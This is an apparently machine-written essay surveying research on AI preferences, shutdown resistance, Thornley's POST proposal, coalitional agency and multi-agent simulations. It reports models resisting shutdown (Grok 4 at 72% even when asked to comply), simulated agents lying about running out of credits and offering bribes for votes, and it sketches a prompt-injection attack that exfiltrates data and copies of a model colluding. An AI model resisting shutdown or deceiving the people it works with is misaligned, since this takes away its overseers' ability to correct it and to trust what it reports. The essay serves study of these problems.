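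Correction can make a model's errors much less incoherent. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, averaging ten answers cuts its error-incoherence from 75% to 23%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

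Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more like a faulty industrial plant than like a determined opponent. This goes beyond most of their evidence. A model that gives random answers to a hard chemistry question may not know the answer, which tells us little about its goals. The safety questions are more relevant, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered one about being disconnected differently almost every time. But the researchers measured how much the text of these open answers differed, and different texts can serve the same aim.

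The researchers also think their tasks gave the models suitable objectives. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect systematic error to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model will pursue the wrong objective more reliably.

### Training agents to keep preferential gaps

In the debate about contracts, Thornley left open whether designers can use training to keep an agent's preferential gaps. He and several colleagues have since trained agents to have one such gap, a lack of preference about how long they run before shutdown. The aim was to keep the agents from resisting shutdown.

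In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues used simple agents that move around a grid and collect coins. In one grid, a run normally lasts four steps, long enough to reach a coin worth 2. Pressing a button adds four steps, enough to reach a coin worth 3. An agent that only maximizes the value of its coins should press the button every time. The researchers wanted the agent to press it half the time and take the best available coin in either case.

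They did this by reducing the reward for run lengths that the agent had already chosen often. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid. In run i, its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c/m).

Here c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen that length. The researchers set λ to 0.9.

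Suppose there are two possible run lengths and the agent has chosen the long one twice. Choosing it a third time multiplies the agent's reward by 0.9, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't deliberately alternate. The researchers proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as possible.

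Thornley and colleagues say an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This definition alone can't distinguish a gap in the agent's preferences from indifference, but changing a coin's value can. An indifferent agent would start to press the button every time if the coin it could reach in a longer run became more valuable. The trained agents should keep choosing at random, because their reward depends only on the share of the available coins they collect.

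The first agents learned this in small grids with little more training than ordinary agents need. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the pattern carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms and tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a language model on written descriptions of grids with five possible actions.

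They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. They measured neutrality as

−Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses them equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

| System | Usefulness | Neutrality | A split that gives this neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
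| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 | about 79% to 21% |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 | about 77% to 23% |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 | about 62% to 38% |

The networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

In a further test, two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. According to a LessWrong post about the study, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training cut Qwen's average probability of doing this from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. After training, it was almost never the most likely choice.

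This is real progress on a situation that wasn't in the training, but the theory behind the proposal predicts that a neutral agent will never pay to change the timing. A model that pays with probability 0.30 on each choice would pay at least once in ten separate choices about 97% of the time.

The experiments show that training can produce preferential gaps and that these gaps can persist in new but similar tasks. They don't test the pressures that are supposed to close the gaps. Nobody offered the agents a series of trades, and the agents had no subagents that could make a contract. The training also rewarded the agents for choosing at random, which developers would have no reason to do in ordinary training.

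### Looking inside a model

Consistent choices could have different causes, so Mazeika and colleagues also examined the models' internal states. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that make predictions from the numbers inside a network. The probes predicted an outcome's utility from a model's internal state as it read a description of that outcome. In larger models, these predicted utilities explained the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices did.

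So these models contain information about how much they prefer each outcome. But a probe can find information that a model never uses to make decisions. A model might represent how much most people would like a parrot, and this could correlate with its choices without causing them. To show that the model uses these utilities to compare outcomes, researchers would have to change them and see whether its choices change as predicted. Even then, several processes could use the same utilities to make different decisions.

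Evidence that a model has many internal parts would need the same caution. If a model's written reasoning reads like a debate, with one voice proposing an answer and another attacking it, the model may have learned that this is a good way to check its work, just as one person can write both sides of a dialogue. Both voices may serve the same goal, a correct answer, and have no conflicting goals to reconcile.

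A shared channel inside a language model wouldn't be enough to show that the model has coherent goals either. Finding something like the global workspace that some theorists see in the brain would show that the model's parts share information, but parts can do that without having preferences, just as a computer's programs can share memory without bargaining over it.

Evidence of bargaining would have to show that the parts have different goals and respond to one another's demands. Researchers could look for a part that gives up influence over one decision in exchange for more influence over another. They could then weaken that part and check whether the others concede less to it.

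### Separate agents in a shared world

Groups of AI agents are easier to study in this respect, because their members certainly exist and researchers can read their messages. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had memories, more than 120 tools, and an energy supply they had to maintain to survive. They could propose rules at a town hall, and a proposal needed 70% approval to pass.

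Four of the towns each ran all ten agents on a single model, a different one in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. Every town had the same starting conditions and the same rules against theft, violence and arson.

| Model | Survivors | Voting | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate, with substantial opposition | Rose throughout |
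| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Few proposals before the town died out | Rose rapidly |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Proposals but no votes | Few |
| All four | 3 | The most votes, but little agreement | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

The Claude town came closest to acting as a unit, but bargaining may not be the reason. Ten copies of one model may agree because they already have similar goals, much as the nearly identical cells in snowflake yeast share interests. Akkil and colleagues themselves classify approval rates above 85% as rubber-stamping.

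Similarity wasn't enough, however. The Grok agents were just as similar to one another, and all of them died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents fought little, but they failed to coordinate and also died out. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors expected similar subagents to cooperate more easily, but in these towns similar agents could also all make the same bad decision.

The towns also provide some evidence about contracts, which the agents could easily propose but rarely completed. The Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two such deals, and no bribe succeeded. In one of the two deals, the recipient publicly rejected it and returned the payment.

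Private information caused problems even in the peaceful town. Agents there told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down without help, although they still had some credits according to the records. The researchers confirmed 18 cases among the Claude agents, more than in any other town. Such exaggeration makes efficient bargains difficult, and it happened among agents that committed no crimes and almost always voted the same way.

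An agent's behaviour also depended on its neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero to 0.04%, or three crimes in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues think agents adopt the norms of those around them. A Grok agent may also have less reason to fight when fewer neighbours attack it, which would change its behaviour without changing its goals.

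These results need to be replicated, because the researchers work for the company that built the simulation and they report one representative run for each town. They say other runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers. They also chose cheaper models rather than each developer's best, so the results don't show what the strongest models would do.

The vote counts also don't show whether any town had coherent preferences. A town could approve every proposal and still adopt conflicting rules, or go round in a cycle as the founders' company did. Akkil and colleagues have released the voting records, so others can check whether a town reversed its decisions. A stronger test would be to give each town the same choices in different orders and see whether it settled on the same ranking each time.

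## What the accounts imply for AI systems' goals

Tests describe AI systems as they are now, but the theories also make predictions about what more training, or self-modification, would do to a system's goals. There are three rival predictions, each with its own premises:

- *Completion.* Training and self-modification fill the gaps in a system's preferences until it maximises one utility function. For this to happen, the gaps must cost something in situations the system actually meets, some process must respond to the cost, and filling the gaps must be the easiest way to avoid it.
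- *A lasting coalition.* The system's goals keep bargaining, and no single goal takes over. The goals must be able to bargain, their agreements must hold, and the bargaining must affect how the goals develop.
- *Chosen gaps.* Designers give a system a particular preferential gap and keep it open. They need a training method that produces the gap, and no stronger pressure may close it later.

A system could fit two of these predictions at once, for example by having complete preferences about everything except one matter that its designers left open.

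### What completion would imply

The completion prediction relies on the contract argument, or on a training process that has the same effect on a system that can't foresee its own losses. Even if the prediction is right, we can infer little from it about what the system would want, because one utility function can cover many goals.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this point to self-preservation. Staying in operation helps with most goals, so many writers infer that most AI agents will resist shutdown. Thorstad concludes that this inference needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight each one gets, because what helps one goal may harm another. For example, a system that gives a weight of 10 to finishing a task and 15 to respecting its operators' wishes will stop when they ask, even if the task is unfinished.

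Ngo once argued that increasingly intelligent AIs would systematise their goals until they became squiggle-maximisers, which use everything they can get to make copies of some tiny pattern that people find worthless. Becoming one requires value systematisation as well as completion, because a system can rank every option and still value many different things.

### Ngo's case for a lasting coalition

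In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo says this might not happen, because people or the AIs themselves may prevent it. An agent usually has reason to protect its goals, but it can't keep them fixed while its concepts change. He imagines a medieval believer whose main goal is to get into heaven, and who then learns that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean basing every decision on increasingly contrived stories in which God existed after all.

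So Ngo expects agents to compromise between preserving their goals and systematising them. He treats the compromise as a bargain, which takes three assumptions:

- Each goal acts as a subagent that understands its situation and looks after its own interests, including its survival.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the others determines how the others change.
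- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

The assumption that goals understand their situation is the most speculative. People still dispute whether whole AI systems have this awareness, and it is harder to establish for their parts. Ngo replies that we can hardly describe conflicts inside people without this assumption. He finds it plausible for large parts, such as a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones. Reports from therapy clients give his view only limited support.

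It is also unclear how bargaining could influence goals that training controls. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts a network's weights without its consent. Ngo answers that in the long term AIs could influence their own training by selecting or writing the training data, by choosing what to try and how to think so as to affect which behaviour gets rewarded, or by persuading people to change the training. For example, a model that writes training examples for its successor could include many in which an assistant refuses to lie. But this shows only that a whole system might protect its goals. Ngo's bargain also requires the separate goals within the system to affect how it uses that influence.

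Finally, nothing outside the agent enforces its agreements. A later, smarter version may find that an earlier version made a burdensome promise by mistake. The earlier version probably wasn't smart enough to predict whether its successor would keep the promise, so the two can't rely on reasoning about each other as equals. Ngo suggests that symmetry might help, because an agent that breaks its past self's promises has to expect its future self to break the ones it makes now. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping promises. Felix's rule of always waiting for the $100 works in much the same way and has the same weakness, because he follows it only while he expects to keep following it.

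As an agent gains resources, keeping its old promises may take a smaller share of them. A promise that requires 5 units of resources takes half of what an agent with 10 units has, but only 0.5% of what an agent with 1,000 has. Ngo hopes that AIs will treat people's wishes like such promises, though he warns against wishful thinking.

If Ngo's assumptions hold, an agent's final goals depend heavily on its early ones. A simple goal that gained influence early could keep that influence even as other parts of the agent became far more intelligent, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does. A squiggle-maximiser would then be the extreme case, in which the drive to systematise has overwhelming bargaining power.

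One commenter supported Ngo by citing the Persian and Roman empires, which were lenient towards local religions and customs and offered communities more stability than independence did. Another commenter replied that this applied only to communities that surrendered. The first conceded that a coalition of this kind might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

Ngo himself calls the idea speculative and vague. He also thinks a coalition can fail if every part has a say in every decision, because the divisions between their responsibilities break down, as they do in ageing organisations. One remedy is to reorganise the parts from time to time, but they may not trust whoever does the reorganising.

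### Thornley's shutdown proposal

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants designers to keep a gap in an AI system's preferences so that it won't stop people from turning it off. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories, or POST for short. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can rank two ten-day lives in any way, but it has no preference between a ten-day life and a twenty-day one, however good or bad either becomes. The woman choosing between two jobs has a narrower gap, since she would take the Lisbon job if the salary rose enough.

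In one of his examples, an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and its operators want to shut it down after one step. The agent can allow the shutdown or give up one paperclip to resist it.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance that it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

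An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it runs for one step or two, it gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown than by resisting, so it allows shutdown.

Thornley calls this property neutrality: the agent never pays to shift probability between different lengths. (The neutrality score in the experiments measured something else, how evenly an agent chose between lengths.) His theorem derives it from two conditions:

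- The agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, meaning lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. This follows from POST and three further conditions, one of which rules out cycles.
- If the agent has no preference between certain lotteries, it won't pay to make one of them more likely than another.

Thornley compares the agent to a customer at an ice cream shop where a spinning wheel determines each customer's flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In the proof, shutdown times correspond to flavours. Resisting shutdown makes the two-step life more likely and the one-step life less likely, but the agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. Resisting also leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip in either case, in exchange for a shift in probability it doesn't want.

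The options in the table are same-length lotteries because each leaves both lengths possible, even though the chances differ. Thornley expects competent agents to see all their real choices this way. If an agent gave some length a probability of zero, no later evidence could change its mind. An agent that instead saw resisting and allowing as a choice between different lengths might pick at random, and so resist some of the time.

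A neutral agent won't resist shutdown if two conditions hold. Resisting must leave it worse off for at least one length of time before shutdown and better off for none, and the agent must never choose an option that it ranks below another available one. Thornley thinks resisting almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. He discusses some exceptions, such as an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The agent would have ignored a button anywhere else, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down.

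With further conditions, including transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley proves that the agent prefers lottery X to a same-length lottery Y whenever

Σ uₗ(X) > Σ uₗ(Y).

Here uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the agent runs for length l, and the sum has one term for each possible length. The formula leaves out how likely each length is. If each paperclip has a utility of 1, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves like a person who is certain they can't affect when they die. Such a person might still invest for the long term, so Thornley thinks the agent can be useful.

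This formula also ranks every pair of options that the agent will actually face. The gap that designers create in training therefore persists in deployment mainly as the agent's disregard for the probability of each length.

### What neutrality costs

That disregard can cost the user money. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent earning money for its user can work for $1, with a 1% chance of being shut down afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it keeps running, it earns another $100. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing only $3. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing brings in a dollar more if it is shut down and a dollar more if it isn't. Thornley answers that the agent will also let people shut it down, so they can retrain it to care about not stealing.

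Thorstad compares such agents to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad calls the lost performance a high safety tax and points out that it has no upper limit. In the grids where agents collected coins, a trained agent would press the button only half the time even if pressing it led to a thousand times as many coins. The experiments' usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it is calculated with the length of each run held fixed.

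Thorstad also doubts that designers need to accept this trade-off. His dog wants to eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. An AI system could respond similarly to a shutdown request, since the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told models partway through a series of maths problems that the models were about to shut down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers asked them to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time.

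These results support Thorstad's claim that requests matter, but Grok 4's behaviour shows why Thornley wants another safeguard. He intends POST as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Whether POST is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely designers are to fail at both.

### Whether a chosen gap would stay open

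Wentworth and Lorell call their contract argument bad news for anyone hoping to make AI safe through incomplete preferences. If systems tend to fill in their missing preferences, they may also fill in the ones left out for safety. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that designers can choose to leave preferences incomplete, as he and his colleagues have since done with simple agents.

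Another commenter suspected that an agent following the Caprice Rule is just completing its preferences slowly, since each arbitrary choice commits it a little further. Thornley answered that this might take a very long time or never finish. For POST, Petersen's proof that trammelling has a limit is a better answer. The proof requires comparability to be transitive, and it is here, because the agent can compare two lives if and only if they are the same length. Whatever the agent has turned down, it can still choose either the best ten-day life or the best twenty-day one.

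In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth feared that the agent might choose a plan in which the button is pressed, or one in which it isn't, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Thornley's later theorem addresses this fear, because stopping the operators would mean giving something up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay neutral, since it may have no reason to protect the gaps in its preferences. Thornley has considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but he wouldn't want to rely on this.

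Neutrality also creates pressure for its own removal because it lowers an agent's expected output. The paperclip agent gives up 0.6 expected paperclips by allowing shutdown. If developers later train it on its total output, or if customers prefer agents that produce more, that pressure will favour agents that resist shutdown. Designers would have to keep rewarding neutrality, or at least avoid rewarding its removal. Thornley is right that designers can choose to do this, but their competitors may not.

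### Where the predictions differ in practice

The goals that developers observe in training may not persist. If a system's preferences tend towards completion, its choices in training won't reveal how it will fill the remaining gaps in those preferences, and systematisation could later override specific values. If Ngo is right, even early goals that seem minor can last. Thornley's account implies that a gap can also last, but only if later training doesn't remove it.

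Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that supports a pessimistic answer. They assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation, the system can shut down or move to states it can keep returning to. For every reward function that favours shutdown, we can make another by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states. The new function fits the training equally well, but it favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to future rewards. The more such states there are, the less likely the system is to prefer shutdown.

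Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. So behaviour in training is some evidence of how a model will behave in new situations, but doesn't guarantee it.

The predictions also differ about what happens when developers remove a bad motive. Suppose a system has three motives: helpfulness, with a weight of 45, pleasing the user, with 35, and avoiding harm, with 20. If the system maximises a weighted sum, removing the wish to please doesn't change how it trades off the other two, so helpfulness still counts 2.25 times as much as avoiding harm.

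If the motives vote and a majority decides, any two can outvote the third, so avoiding harm starts with as much power as helpfulness. Once the developers remove the wish to please, a bad motive, helpfulness has 45 of the remaining 65 votes and decides every outcome. Avoiding harm then has no power, even though it is a good motive and the developers didn't change it.

Developers could change the balance without removing any of the AI's parts. Ngo suggests a part that shares human values might gain influence because it could easily warn people about the other parts, even if it never did. Thornley's proposal depends much less on this balance, because POST allows almost any preferences among lives of the same length.

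A third difference concerns how easily similar parts cooperate. Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors expect them to cooperate more easily than dissimilar ones. If so, a group of copies of one model should come to act as a single agent sooner than a group of different models, though the simulated towns gave only mixed support for this. Uniting quickly could be a disadvantage when one system is supposed to check another, because two copies of the same model may overlook the same mistakes or find it easy to collude.

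### A theory for wholes and parts

Kulveit thinks that AI safety lacks the mathematics to describe such arrangements. In *Hierarchical Agency*, he considers systems in which it helps to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a company and its departments. He wants a theory in which wholes and parts are the same kind of object. A theory that starts with agents who vote and ends with a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent and can't become part of something larger in the same way.

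The theory should also describe conflicts between levels. A company might want its employees to be more loyal, for example, or gain power at their expense. Kulveit compares the subject today to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood part of strategy but had no common mathematics for it. He sees some promise in active inference, a theory from neuroscience that represents both goals and expectations as beliefs.

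Kulveit applies this to AI because training may produce parts that track different objectives, such as being helpful and being harmless. The whole could then change as the parts interact, especially if the system helps prepare its own training data. He wants to define precisely what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, or for values to change fairly. Some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, and he would rather have his own motives cooperate. So far he has described what the theory should do but hasn't provided it.

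### Building AI from separate parts

Designers can also decide in advance what the parts will be. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend building AI from specialised agents with deliberate limits on what each can know and do. A company's assistant, for example, shouldn't combine access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication in one agent, because an attacker could plant instructions on a web page that make the agent send the data out. If designers split these powers between agents, they can monitor what the agents send each other.

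Some of the parts needn't be agents. A navigation app can plan a route without having a goal of reaching the destination, so a system can contain a part that plans but has no goals of its own.

The main difficulty is coordination. A very capable agent that directs the others and has access to everything would be the kind of single powerful system the design was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues therefore want coordinators to have limits too, for instance through narrow mandates or several coordinators that check one another. They accept that the whole system will be less capable than a single agent with the same computing power. A single agent may also do better on tasks that require a long chain of reasoning or one shared context.

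The argument about contracts suggests another difficulty, since designers would regard some deals among the parts as collusion. The parts therefore stay separate only if the designers can keep monitoring their communication or make such deals hard to enforce.

### Whether the inner structure matters

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* wasn't convinced that hierarchy is so important, but agreed that someone should work out when a group counts as one agent. Under the simple test the reviewer proposed, a group has a collective intention if its joint decision is the single best one for some beliefs and some utility function.

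Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both choose heads, the pair could be an agent that wants two heads. If both toss, each choice could make sense for that player, who may expect the other to predict a choice of heads or tails. But two tosses can't be the single best decision for the pair, because they give an average over four outcomes and the pair could have picked the best of the four directly. The reviewer thinks that if a test of this kind showed that a person counts as one agent, AI designers might not have to worry about whether people have many parts.

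A commenter on *Coalitional agency* complained that the only reason the post gives for using coalitions is that they reduce some problems of other designs, and that the post needs a clearer account of what a goal is. On this view, an AI system's inner structure matters only if it helps the system form beliefs or pursue goals, so we could ignore the coalition if a simpler design did both equally well.

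Ngo's critics also pointed out that a single agent could choose to follow a coalition's wishes without being a coalition itself. The two would still respond differently to a change in their goals. If training removed the single agent's wish to consult others, no other part of it would object. In a real coalition, the parts that stood to lose influence would have a reason to resist.
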